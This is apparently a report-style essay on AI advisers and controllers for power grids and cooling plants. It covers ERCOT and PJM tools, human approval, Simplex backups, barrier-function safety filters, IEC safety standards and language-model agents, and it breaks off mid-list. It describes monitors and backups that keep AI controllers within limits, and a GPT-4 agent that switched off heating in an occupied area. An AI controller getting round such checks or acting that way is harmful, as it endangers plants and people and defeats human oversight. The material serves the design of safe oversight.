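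False alarms can weaken the same protection. The agencies ask owners to compare an AI's false positives with the number of real events, and an invented example shows why. A detector checks 10,000 readings a day, five of which reveal a real fault. It catches all five and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, so the operator receives about 105 alerts, of which 100 are false. The operator learns to expect nearly every alert to be wrong, even though the detector classifies 99 per cent of readings correctly.

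### What AI does in grid control rooms today

Most of the AI systems that grid operators have described publicly give advice, and several are still experiments. ERCOT, which manages about 90 per cent of the electric load in Texas, has built two forecasting tools, described in its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how full the grid's batteries will be, and the other predicts demand from large customers who can adjust their consumption. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The forecast is an average of seven machine-learning models, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather. Staff read the results in a web-based analysis tool and decide what to do.

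ERCOT is also developing a detector for odd market prices that would alert staff to the likely cause. Most of these prices have come from wrong data entering the program that dispatches generators in real time, and some of the errors could go unnoticed for more than six months under the present rule-based checks. This experience supports using AI as an adviser, but it also counts against relying on human oversight alone, since people watching a dispatch program's results can miss errors in its inputs.

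ERCOT's use of machine learning for contingency screening, which means simulating possible failures to see which would cause trouble, is still mostly a plan. The calculation that optimises dispatch while allowing for such failures takes so long that ERCOT has to limit how many it studies in real time. Machine learning might speed it up and allow a broader range of studies. The task suits an advisory system because a fast model can flag dangerous cases for conventional software to check exactly, and a missed case leaves the operator no worse off than today as long as the existing screening continues.

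ERCOT lists language-model assistants only as a possibility. They might interpret the state of the grid and recommend emergency actions such as load shedding. ERCOT considers them promising as support under expert oversight, but says their probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications. It attributes the slow adoption of machine learning in general partly to the difficulty of interpreting and explaining AI.

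PJM's experiments show that even AI that only advises operators takes a lot of work. One model forecast some power exchanges with neighbouring grids very well, but PJM dropped it because nobody had time to maintain it. PJM also ended a project that could show a storm crossing the region as a trail of anomalies in the load data, because it gave operators no guidance on how to respond. A third project was meant to detect from utilities' outage tickets when new equipment was about to go live. Each utility wrote its tickets differently and the text needed too much preparation, so PJM left this critical task to people. A chatbot that searches PJM's manuals and tariff did better. After several months of testing, Walter and colleagues judged it imperfect but potentially a great help to productivity.

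The most ambitious American assistant is eGridGPT, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, the government laboratory formerly called NREL. It combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulation of the grid that runs on live measurements. As Choi and colleagues describe it, an operator might ask whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance. The software writes a short program that fetches the right files and runs the stability tool. If the result shows cascading outages, the software writes another program to look for a remedy, such as moving generation or switching a line. The digital twin tests the remedy before it reaches the operator, who reviews and adjusts it.

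The digital twin is a better check than a second answer from the language model, because it calculates power flows from physics. But it depends on the same network data as the language model. If a switch is open in reality but closed in the data, the language model's remedy can pass the simulation and still not work on the real grid.

In December 2025, Kroposki presented a related tool for alarm floods, which takes the operator through a problem with yes-or-no questions. In his example, measurements have stopped arriving from several substations, and the tool asks whether to restart the data link. Lines are overloading, so it asks whether to rerun the power-flow calculation. Frequency is falling, so it asks whether to redispatch generators through automatic generation control. Then it warns of a possible energy emergency within two hours and brings up the official procedure. The operator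 answers each question with one word, although the first two concern data and calculations and a yes to the third would change the output of power stations.

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype for AI voltage control at the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company in China. The software takes a new snapshot of the grid every five minutes, and an RL agent proposes settings within a second to keep voltages in range and reduce transmission losses. The published results come from numerical studies on those snapshots. They are good evidence that the agent can find useful settings quickly, but not that it can control a province's voltage unsupervised.

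| System | What the AI does | Status when described | Advises or acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT battery and demand forecasts | Predicts the next hours and days | In use, 2025 | Advises |
| ERCOT price-anomaly detector | Finds bad inputs to dispatch | In development, 2025 | Advises |
| PJM load-shedding method | Proposes which lines to switch off | Tested, 2024 | Advises |
| PJM manuals chatbot | Finds rules and procedures | Pilot, 2024 | Advises |
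| eGridGPT | Runs studies and suggests remedies | Research platform, 2024–2025 | Advises |
| Alarm tool (Kroposki) | Diagnoses alarms and asks to proceed | Presented in 2025 | Advises, and asks before each step |
| Jiangsu voltage agent | Proposes voltage settings | Prototype in control centre, 2020 | Proposes actions, assessed in numerical studies |

News from 2026 also supports this case. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is paying for AI tools that support operators in real time. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) describes ERCOT's work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new grid connections, which doesn't involve real-time control. In an April 2026 survey of executives at 60 American utilities, covered in T&D World's *Deloitte*, the most mature uses of AI were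 inspecting equipment, monitoring its condition, detecting faults early and managing outages. ISON (2024), a network of system operators, reported similar plans two years earlier, including custom chatbots for desk procedures and research into AI for decision support.

### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

Researchers have gone much further in simulation. Since 2019, the French transmission operator RTE and its partners have run a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Each team enters an agent that operates a simulated grid. Every five simulated minutes, the agent receives data on demand, generation and the loading of each line. It can disconnect or reconnect lines and change how equipment is connected inside a substation, and in later rounds it can also adjust generators. If a line stays overloaded for too long, the simulator disconnects it. The line's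 power then moves to other lines, which may overload in turn. The run ends early if the grid can no longer supply its customers.

Rearranging a substation's connections diverts power from a congested line and costs far less than paying a power station to change its output. But even a medium-sized grid has tens of thousands of possible arrangements, many more than an operator can try in a few minutes.

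*Winning the L2RPN Challenge* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that won a 2020 round of the competition. The agent acts only when a power line nears its limit. Its upper level then picks a target arrangement for the grid, and its lower level decides in which order to change the substations. The agent judges an arrangement by the state of the grid just after the switching, before demand changes again. Different switching sequences can lead to the same arrangement, so this saves the agent from learning the value of each sequence separately. It kept the grid from collapsing in every test scenario.

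The organisers made the next round harder. In one track an opponent cut lines without warning, and in the other the share of renewable generation varied. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues won both with the method in *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (2021). Their neural network proposes a short list of actions, a simulator tries out each one, and the agent takes the best that satisfies the constraints. To train the network, the team made many small random changes to its weights and moved the weights in the direction that gave better runs. The design resembles the cooling controller of Luo and colleagues, but the competition supplied the simulator, whereas a real control room has only an approximate model of its grid.

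The organisers changed the 2021 competition to reward agents that know when to call for help, because they expected operators to stay in charge for the foreseeable future (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, *Learning to Run a Power Network with Trust*). An agent could raise an alarm when it had little confidence in its own actions, and had to name the part of the grid where it expected trouble. Each alarm used up some of a limited budget that represented the operator's attention, so an agent that raised alarms constantly had no budget left when it needed one. An agent scored well if it raised the alarm early enough before a failure for a person to act.

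This division of work is useful because the operator can concentrate on the cases the agent finds hard instead of approving every routine action. But it depends on the agent recognising those cases, and an agent can be confident and wrong. The budget was also simulated, so the competition could not test whether a tired operator would understand an alarm and find a remedy in time.

### Approval as a formality

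Critics of this position expect the human decision to become a formality. An operator who has agreed with the AI 500 times has little reason to study its next recommendation, and may press "yes" just to clear the screen. The company then has someone to blame but no real check on the AI. Operators of Google's data centres also complained that approving recommendations took effort.

Supporters can answer that the effort spent checking an action should depend on its consequences. Most setpoint changes in a cooling plant matter little. Orders to disconnect customers are rare and serious, and the control room has trained staff on duty anyway, so a ten-minute check adds little to their work. On this reasoning, approval makes sense for emergency switching and load shedding, and much less for moving a chiller setpoint by one degree within fixed limits. A good interface could also let operators restart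 a data link with one keystroke, but require them to look at the simulation and at least one alternative before redispatching power stations.

This answer is convincing when operators have time to think. Fast-moving emergencies are harder, and people who favour AI assistance disagree about them. Walter and colleagues want human judgement above all in emergencies. Kroposki's list of functions for the future control room includes automation "especially in emergency condition", alongside better recommendations for operators. Both have a point, because emergencies differ. When a known fault sets off thousands of alarms, the right response may be standard and speed matters most. When several unrelated things fail at once, as in the 2022 storm, someone has to decide which of the usual assumptions no longer hold, but the two kinds of emergency can look alike in the first few minutes.

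A utility could measure whether approval has become a formality. It could count how often operators reject or change recommendations, include a few deliberately bad ones in training, and review cases in which operators wrongly approved a recommendation. These checks require a record of the AI's inputs, what it recommended and what the operator did next.

Many utilities may not have such a record. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said in October that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, but other evidence fits it. In a survey by the consultancy Grant Thornton (2026), only 17 per cent of energy leaders said their organisations were ready for an independent audit of how they govern AI, although 64 per cent of energy boards had made AI risk part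 of their regular oversight. Grant Thornton sells advice on such matters, so it has a commercial interest in reporting such a gap. An opinion article in Utility Dive warns that utilities whose AI monitoring tools keep poor records will have to admit to auditors that they can't explain the AI's conclusions, or invent explanations afterwards.

New York regulators are auditing how utilities use AI and see a risk in the utilities' growing dependence on it (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). Even without an auditor, the missing records are a problem for an owner who relies on human approval. If an operator approves a bad recommendation and the grid stays up by luck, nobody will be able to find out later whether the AI misread the data, the operator failed to check the recommendation, or the screen left out a fact the operator needed.

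## The case for requiring proof or certification first

Operators can approve a bad recommendation, and limits on an AI may depend on predictions that turn out wrong. Control theorists and functional-safety engineers therefore don't want safety to depend on the AI or on an attentive person. They would let a learned controller optimise, but only if a simpler component keeps the plant safe whatever the learned controller does. Engineers must be able to verify that the simpler component meets its specification under stated conditions, either by mathematical proof or by the documented checks that a standard prescribes.

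Supporters argue that checking whether a control setting is safe is easier than finding the cheapest one. Finding the cheapest settings for a chiller plant means weighing dozens of interacting variables. Checking that a room will stay below 27°C requires little more than its temperature, the heat its servers give off and the cooling it receives. An engineer can test every branch of a short program that makes this check, but not every response of a large neural network. Conventional optimisation software can report that it has failed to find a solution. A neural network gives an output even for a state that the plant cannot physically reach, according to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of building control.

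Luo and colleagues tested a controller at two commercial sites. It used the same neural networks to estimate energy use and to judge safety, so a gap in the training data could make an action look both energy-efficient and safe. The controller also had separate safety checks, as at Google's data centres, but supporters of requiring proof first want those checks shown to be sufficient by themselves.

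### A backup that engineers can verify

The best-known arrangement is the Simplex design, which *GURU* (2026), a proposal for AI agents in engineering, credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which nobody has proved safe, runs the plant most of the time. A simple, safe controller is the backup, and a monitor switches between the two. Engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running, and have since applied it to aircraft and spacecraft.

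The proof covers the monitor and the backup. Engineers identify the plant states from which the backup is certain to recover without breaking a limit, and show that the monitor will hand control to the backup before the plant leaves those states. Because the proof has to allow for anything the AI might do between two checks, the owner can retrain or replace the AI without repeating it. A conventional control sequence that takes over after the AI has broken a limit doesn't meet this standard.

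The backup also has to work differently from the AI. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that running several copies of a program gives little protection against design faults, because the copies share them. Engineers use the term common-mode failure when one cause makes many supposedly independent units fail together. In nuclear plants, software faults shared by identical copies are the main worry about digital controls, and *GURU* names diversity of design as the established defence. Two copies of a neural network would misjudge a heatwave in the same way, but a neural network and a simple temperature control loop probably would not, unless both read the same faulty thermometer.

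### Filters that correct each action

When a Simplex monitor intervenes, the AI loses control of the plant, whereas a safety filter leaves the AI in control and changes only its unsafe actions, by as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, a measure *h* of how far the plant is from its limit. The plant is safe as long as *h*(*x*) ≥ 0, where *x* is its state. For a server hall with a limit of 27°C, *h* could be 27 minus the temperature.

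Suppose the state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the control action. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines *h* as a control barrier function if, for every safe state, the plant has some available action that satisfies

∇h(x)<sup>T</sup>(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

(Strictly, the definition applies this requirement to the best value that the available actions can achieve.) The first term is the rate at which the margin *h* changes. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and grows as the margin grows. The margin may therefore shrink quickly far from the limit but only slowly close to it. At the limit the margin cannot shrink at all, so the plant never crosses the limit.

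A controller that acts in steps uses a similar rule:

h(x<sub>t+1</sub>) ≥ (1 − κ) h(x<sub>t</sub>), with 0 < κ ≤ 1

Each step may use up at most a fraction κ of the remaining margin. After *n* steps, at least (1 − κ)<sup>n</sup> of the original margin is left, so the margin never becomes negative. The filter finds the action closest to the AI's proposal that satisfies the rule, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a projection. With the continuous rule and simple bounds on the actions, this is a convex quadratic programme, which standard software solves reliably.

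### A server hall with two degrees to spare

A hypothetical server hall gives off 1,000 kW of heat and warms by one degree for every 100 MJ that the cooling fails to remove. It is at 25°C and may not exceed 27°C. The filter acts every five minutes with κ = 1/5, so the temperature may rise by at most a fifth of the remaining margin in each step, which is 0.4°C in the first step.

The AI proposes 700 kW of cooling. In five minutes, the servers release 300 MJ of heat and the cooling removes 210 MJ. The remaining 90 MJ would warm the hall by 0.9°C, but the filter allows a rise of only 0.4°C, which corresponds to 40 MJ. The cooling therefore has to remove at least 260 MJ in those 300 seconds, which requires about 867 kW, so the filter raises the AI's 700 kW to that figure.

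A Simplex monitor could allow the AI's 700 kW cooling setting for a while. If the backup needed five minutes to raise cooling to 1,000 kW, and cooling stayed at the AI's setting in the meantime, the monitor would have to switch to the backup by the time the hall reached 26.1°C, because the hall would warm by another 0.9°C before the backup took effect.

Suppose the thermometer reads one degree low, showing 25°C when the hall is at 26°C and has only one degree of margin. A fifth of that margin is 0.2°C, or 20 MJ, so the cooling should remove 280 MJ, which takes about 933 kW. The filter relies on the thermometer's reading, so it still applies 867 kW. If the AI keeps asking for less cooling than the filter allows, the hall passes its limit within 20 minutes, while the thermometer still shows almost a degree to spare.

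| Minutes | Thermometer | True temperature | Cooling the filter applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.00°C | 26.00°C | 867 kW |
| 5 | 25.40°C | 26.40°C | 893 kW |
| 10 | 25.72°C | 26.72°C | 915 kW |
| 15 | 25.98°C | 26.98°C | 932 kW |
| 20 | 26.18°C | 27.18°C | 945 kW |

The mathematics is still correct, but the guarantee fails because the proof depends on an accurate reading. If engineers know that the thermometer may be wrong by up to one degree, they can set the filter's limit to 26°C. The filter will then require 933 kW at a reading of 25°C, and the hall will stay below 27°C even if the thermometer is wrong by that much. When the thermometer is right, the hall will run cooler than it needs to.

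The plant must also be able to do what the filter requires. If a chiller fails and the hall can get only 900 kW of cooling, the hall warms by 0.3°C every five minutes whatever the AI does. Above 25.5°C, no available action satisfies the rule. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* identifies this as the main difficulty with barrier functions. Using one is straightforward, but engineers must first find one that the plant can always satisfy within its equipment limits.

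### Why a constraint in training guarantees less

Constrained RL aims at safety through training. Designers give the learner a reward to maximise and a limit on violations. As Su and colleagues explain, the limit often applies to an expected total:

E[Σ γ<sup>t</sup>d<sub>t</sub>] ≤ ε

where *d<sub>t</sub>* is the violation at step *t*, γ the discount factor and ε the amount that the designers will tolerate. A common method, Lagrangian relaxation, subtracts the violations from the reward after multiplying them by a weight λ. Training raises λ when there are too many violations and lowers it when there are few.

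A constraint on average violations can still allow many on a single day. A controller that breaks no limits for 99 days and then breaks ten on the hottest day of the summer averages 0.1 violations a day, the same as one that breaks a single limit every tenth day. Both satisfy the constraint, but the first may shut down a server hall.

Su and colleagues say that most power-system constraints must hold at every instant. They list projection, shielding, safety layers and Lyapunov methods (which use an energy-like function to prove stability) as ways to guarantee this. They say that Lagrangian relaxation, penalties and barrier functions used to modify the learning process can only encourage it. The filter in the server hall is stronger than these because it also checks every action after training.

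Unlike Su and colleagues, the review of building control lists Lagrangian methods among the remedies that impose hard constraints. For a single step, Su and colleagues have the better argument, because a weight adjusted during training does not block any action once the controller is running. However, the review usefully calls for developers to state the permitted range and report violations in the same terms as the guarantee they claim. A developer who promises safety at every step should therefore not report only a monthly average.

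### What the experiments have measured

Researchers have tested safe reinforcement learning on power systems mostly in simulation. Su and colleagues found few real-world trials, and these were mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management.

In one task of the simulated benchmark *PowerZooJax* (2026), agents use batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads to keep the voltages on a local network within 6 per cent of their nominal value. Under ordinary conditions, there were almost no violations with any method, or even with no control at all. An owner would therefore learn very little from a safety test under such conditions. The methods differed once the researchers increased the load. The table gives the average number of steps with a violation per 48-step run.

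| Method | Steps with a violation | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.23 | 0.5% |
| Droop control, a conventional rule | 0.33 | 0.7% |
| Constrained RL (Lagrangian) | 0.83 | 1.7% |
| No control | 0.93 | 1.9% |

The constrained learner broke the limits more than three times as often as the ordinary one, and did little better than no control. One task is not enough to reject the method, but the result supports the view that a constraint applied in training may not hold under conditions that training did not cover. Droop control, the conventional rule, offered no guarantee either. When the researchers narrowed the voltage band to 4 per cent either side of nominal, the voltage left the band in 12 per cent of steps under droop control, compared with 18 per cent under no control.

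*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports a controller that changes how the parts of a network connect. A language model helped train it by adding better examples of what to do in difficult situations. The controller kept the monthly voltage violation ratio below 0.5 per cent, compared with between 1.5 and 4.3 per cent with no intervention. The improvement is large, but the baseline is weak because real grids have some form of voltage control. The result is also not a guarantee, since a ratio of 0.5 per cent would permit one or two violations a day if it applied to five-minute steps.

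People can also make training safer. In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026), people correct some of the learner's actions, which reduces voltage violations during training but slightly increases power losses. The violation rate covers the actions the system carried out, including the corrected ones. The paper therefore concludes that the method reduces unsafe exploration, but that these results alone don't establish that the learned controller is safe without human help.

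Cooling plants can support the grid by briefly cutting their consumption, a service called operating reserve. *District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve* (Yu, Hui and colleagues, 2021) studies a plant that sends chilled water to many buildings. Such plants can draw up to 100 MW, so one that fails to deliver a promised reduction may cause problems for the grid operator. Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to set the water flow, and added a safe layer that adjusts any control signal that would break the plant's power limits. Comfort in the buildings is part of the reward, so the controller may sacrifice some of it. The reward also discourages a surge in consumption when the plant cools the buildings down again. Yu and colleagues tested the method in numerical studies based on a real plant, but did not use it to run the plant. They cite similar schemes for voltage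 control and emergency load shedding.

Some researchers try to certify the learned controller itself. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) does this after training, using Lipschitz constants, which bound how much an output can change when an input changes by a given amount. The method computes a bound for the neural network and estimates another for the building from temperature records. It then uses both to check that room temperatures stay within a safe range. The estimate for the building is less reliable because the records may not include the fastest possible changes, such as those caused by a door left open in January.

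Even researchers who specialise in verification doubt that pre-deployment evidence is enough. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that no amount of design-stage testing and verification can guarantee that a learning system will meet only the situations its designers anticipated, so it adds a Simplex-style monitor and backup.

### How IEC 61508 grades a safety function

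Functional-safety engineers usually rely on certification rather than mathematical proof. Their general standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers safety functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment, such as a system that shuts off a boiler when the pressure gets too high.

Engineers first estimate how severe the harm from a hazard would be, how often people are exposed, whether they could avoid it and how likely it is to occur. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* shows how these four estimates determine the required safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function that acts only occasionally, SIL 1 means it fails dangerously on fewer than one in ten demands, and each higher level divides that figure by ten. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 means fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000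 hours. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, sets the lowest failure rate that can be claimed for a single system at one dangerous failure per 100,000 demands, or one per billion hours.

An owner can't realistically establish such figures by watching an AI run. The owner would have to run the system for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 100,000 hours. Zhan and colleagues' data centre trial lasted 2,000 hours, 1/150 of that time. The comparison is rough, because a breach of an operating limit is less serious than a dangerous failure. Certification therefore has to depend on how engineers designed and checked the system.

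The IEC standard has a weakness in its treatment of design errors. Engineers can estimate the rates of random hardware failures from experience with parts, but design errors are systematic, meaning the same conditions produce the same failure every time. IEC accepts that the probability of such failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it lets a manufacturer claim the target figure after meeting all the requirements. Those requirements come from industry experience and judgement. Industry has long experience with conventional software but much less with neural networks, whose behaviour comes from data rather than a written specification.

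### What the standards bodies say about AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India's standards body adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), notes that mature safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. It tries to fill this gap by sorting AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra verification, to reach the required risk reduction. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. Deep learning models usually fall into Class II or III.

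The report also grades how the AI is used. Level A covers AI inside a safety system, and Level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing one. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. Level D covers AI that has no effect on the safety function, because engineers have separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour. Existing standards are enough for Level D, whatever the class of AI.

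An AI that picks chiller setpoints may belong in Level C rather than Level D, even if the cut-outs are separate, because TR 5469's example of Level C is an AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. Suppose a cut-out fails on one demand in 100. If the old controls triggered it once in ten years, a dangerous failure would happen about once in 1,000 years. If an AI runs the plant closer to its limits and triggers the cut-out every year, a dangerous failure would happen about once in 100 years, even though the cut-out itself is unchanged. A filter that keeps the AI away from the cut-out's threshold would help an owner justify Level D.

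The report's example scheme also restricts an AI at Levels A to C to learning during development, whereas one at Level D may keep learning in operation. The controller in Luo and colleagues' trials retrained its networks every day, so it would have to qualify for Level D. According to the report, a system that keeps changing gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

It describes several protective arrangements, including a backup without AI, a supervisor that enforces limits, and redundant models that vote. It recommends barrier functions for equipment that responds slowly, because a fixed limit on the AI's output doesn't account for the plant's current state. For example, a setting of 700 kW that is harmless in a hall at 22°C is dangerous in one at 26.9°C.

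TR 5469 gives information but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's page for the first part, includes architectures in which a conventional safety function protects a system that uses AI. The series was still in preparation in 2026, and comments on a committee draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April.

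The third edition of IEC 61508 refers to this work. The 2025 draft applies to Class I software, and to Class II if developers also meet TS 22440, but not to Class III. Voting on the general part closed on 13 November 2026, according to a listing of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*, so the 2010 edition is still in use. A manufacturer who wanted to certify a neural network as a safety function in December 2026 would have to work from a draft, while one who put a conventional safety function around the network could use published rules.

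### Ordinary and protective controls in buildings

Building equipment has had a similar division for years. IEC 60730 covers automatic controls, such as thermostats and burner controls, for household appliances and similar equipment. Microchip's *Software Classes*, a chip maker's guide, summarises the standard's three software classes. The safety of the equipment does not depend on Class A functions. Class B software prevents hazards if a fault occurs outside the software. Class C software has to prevent hazards without help from other protective devices.

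Some furnaces run so hot that the burner control can monitor the temperature instead of detecting a flame. If the temperature falls below a set limit, the control has to shut the burner down or go back to detecting the flame. A checklist from the testing company Intertek puts this whole function, including the sensor, in Class C. By contrast, choosing a comfortable room temperature is Class A, provided that separate controls prevent overheating.

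An AI could set the room temperature as a Class A function, while a conventional Class B or C control could still shut off the burner. If the owner removed that control because the AI seemed reliable, the AI would take over its safety role and have to meet the stricter class. The current general part of the standard is IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2022), and a part published in May 2026 for another type of control still builds on it.

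### Proofs that depend on a model

Critics object that a proof applies to a model of the plant, and the real plant may differ. Su and colleagues accept that a controller can satisfy its constraints in theory and break them in practice, because simulations are inexact and demand and renewable output are uncertain. In the server hall, new equipment might raise the heat load to 1,100 kW without anyone updating the filter. If the AI kept requesting as little cooling as possible, the filter would work as designed, but the temperature would still settle at 28.5°C, which is 1.5°C above the limit.

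The objection is stronger when the barrier function is learned by machine learning. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) warns that such a function gives no guarantee of correctness without formal verification. It proposes verifying the function while the system runs, checking only a short way ahead. This is easier than proving it for every possible state in advance, but the check still needs a model that predicts the near future well.

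Supporters reply that every kind of assurance depends on assumptions, and a proof at least makes them explicit, while the assumptions inside a neural network are much harder to list. The server hall's filter assumes a heat load, a rate of warming, an accurate thermometer and enough cooling. Engineers can measure the first two, add a second thermometer, and sound an alarm when the hall warms faster than the model allows. This reply is good for a server hall, where the physics is simple and a few instruments can detect a wrong assumption, but weaker for a plant whose designers don't know which assumptions matter.

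### The price of a filter

Filters also reduce performance. TR 5469 warns that crude limits can restrict an AI so much that it behaves like the limiter, which removes the reason for using the AI. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) adds that filters can make a system chatter, or switch rapidly between actions, which in a cooling plant would wear out valves and compressors. A Simplex design, by contrast, can give the AI freedom only inside the region from which engineers have proved that the backup can recover, and a cautious proof may cover only a small part of the region where recovery is possible.

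In the server hall, the filter adds 167 kW of cooling for five minutes, which removes about 14 kWh more heat. Much of this extra cooling reduces the cooling needed later, because the hall ends the step half a degree cooler. The owner mainly loses the freedom to postpone cooling until electricity is cheaper or the night air is colder. An AI that trains with the filter in place can learn to plan around it, for example by cooling the hall in advance.

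Engineers can also make the proof less restrictive. Jäger and colleagues' design computes the safe region from current conditions while the system runs, and chooses among several backup controllers. In tests on path tracking for mobile robots, the design stayed safe when they introduced faults. A data centre could similarly allow the AI more freedom on a cool night than on the hottest afternoon of the year, when the backup has less cooling to spare.

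Both objections are harder to answer on a power grid. A filter for dispatch would have to enforce the N−1 rule in a system whose physics is nonlinear and whose layout changes with every switching operation. In some designs, a neural network proposes a solution and a conventional calculation repairs it until it satisfies every constraint. The review of building control cautions that in the worst case this may be no faster than conventional optimisation alone, which would cancel the speed advantage that makes AI attractive for dispatch. Protecting one battery or one cooling plant is a much smaller problem, and requiring proof there is already practical. For dispatch across a region, requiring proof would for now mean that the AI proposes actions and conventional software checks them.

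## The case for language-model agents as operators

A safety filter needs a model of the plant, and a learned controller needs data from the plant or a simulator. Somebody has to prepare these for every building, and supporters of language-model agents believe this work keeps advanced control out of ordinary buildings. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). They note that many buildings are decades old, repeatedly altered and poorly documented, so connecting an advanced controller often takes more effort than the expected savings justify. A building management system may list thousands of sensors under cryptic names that differ between manufacturers, and the information needed to interpret them is scattered across manuals and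 maintenance records.

A language model can read all of this. It could also take account of facts that never reach a numerical controller, such as a note that a pump is away for repair or a complaint that the corner office is cold. Operators can question it in ordinary language, and it can call an established solver to do the arithmetic. Supporters therefore want the agent to gather the facts, decide what to calculate and interpret the result, as an engineer does.

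Some evidence suggests that this saves work. Neubauer and colleagues describe four agents that together cut the time an expert needs to write a building energy model from four hours to nine minutes. Another system was about 30 per cent better at extracting information from the mixed documents of 13 real buildings. However, Neubauer and colleagues warn that a generated model may run without errors and still have the wrong geometry or schedules. For grids, *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) argues that operators can connect their existing software to agents at limited cost through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between language models and other programs.

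### A building agent in a Yokohama office

*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known field test, which ran in early 2024 in a 322 m² office in Yokohama with seven heating and cooling units and about 19 people on average. The test used GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, with no extra training for the building. Every two hours during the working day, software prompted the model for new settings.

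The prompt gave the model the role of an HVAC manager who must keep people comfortable and use little energy. For each unit, it listed the room temperature, the current setpoint, an energy estimate and the occupants' latest comfort votes, from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). It also included the outdoor temperature, the sunlight, and the day's earlier settings with the results two hours after each one. The energy estimate was crude, counting 3 kW whenever the setpoint was at least 1.5°C above the room temperature and nothing otherwise. In one version of the system, a second model also wrote a description of a floor map marked with temperatures and people.

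The prompt told GPT-4 to stay between 18°C and 26°C. The software asked GPT-4 the same question ten times and used the most frequent answer for each unit. That answer could also be to switch the unit off. People then checked the settings and entered them by hand, so the agent had no connection to the equipment.

Sawada and colleagues compared this with the office's usual winter setting, a constant 23°C in automatic mode. Without the map, the agent cut electricity use by 48 per cent and improved the comfort score by 26 per cent. With the map, it cut electricity use by 35 per cent and improved comfort by about the same amount. But without the map, the agent could switch off the heating in an occupied area because nobody there had voted.

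The published figures imply that the baseline was about 82 kWh a day, so the version with the map saved roughly 29 kWh a day. It cost $3.62 a day to run, which the saving would cover if electricity cost more than about 13 cents per kWh. This excludes the cost of the sensors and of the staff who entered the settings.

A constant 23°C is an easy baseline to beat. The agent often chose 19°C or 20°C and switched units off when people were comfortable. A timer with a lower setpoint might have achieved much of the same saving. The team ran each method in two separate periods and used a regression to adjust for outdoor temperature and occupancy, but the version without the map ran for only 13 days. The result is good evidence that a general-purpose model can choose acceptable setpoints for a small office from a written description, but it doesn't show that the model controls an office better than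 conventional methods would.

Simulations suggest that a language model may control a building less well than a controller developed for the task. Sawada and colleagues cite work by Ahn and colleagues in which ChatGPT reduced a virtual office's energy use by 16.8 per cent, compared with 24.1 per cent for deep reinforcement learning. In another simulation, GPT-4 roughly matched reinforcement learning but did worse than model predictive control. Supporters can accept these results and still prefer the language model for a building where nobody would pay to develop the better controller.

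*ThermoLLM* (2026), which proposes a language-model controller for multi-zone buildings, cites the Yokohama trial as part of its evidence that such control is "already highly feasible". The trial supports this claim for choosing setpoints, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent can run the equipment unsupervised.

### A grid agent on a simulated network

Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Agent*, built a system that repairs a grid after something has gone wrong, for example when lines are overloaded, voltages are out of range or a fault has cut off part of the network. It works in a loop:

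1. A program reads the network's layout and measurements and lists every violation.
2. A language model, the planner, receives this list with a description of the network. On a large network, the description summarises the healthy parts to save space.
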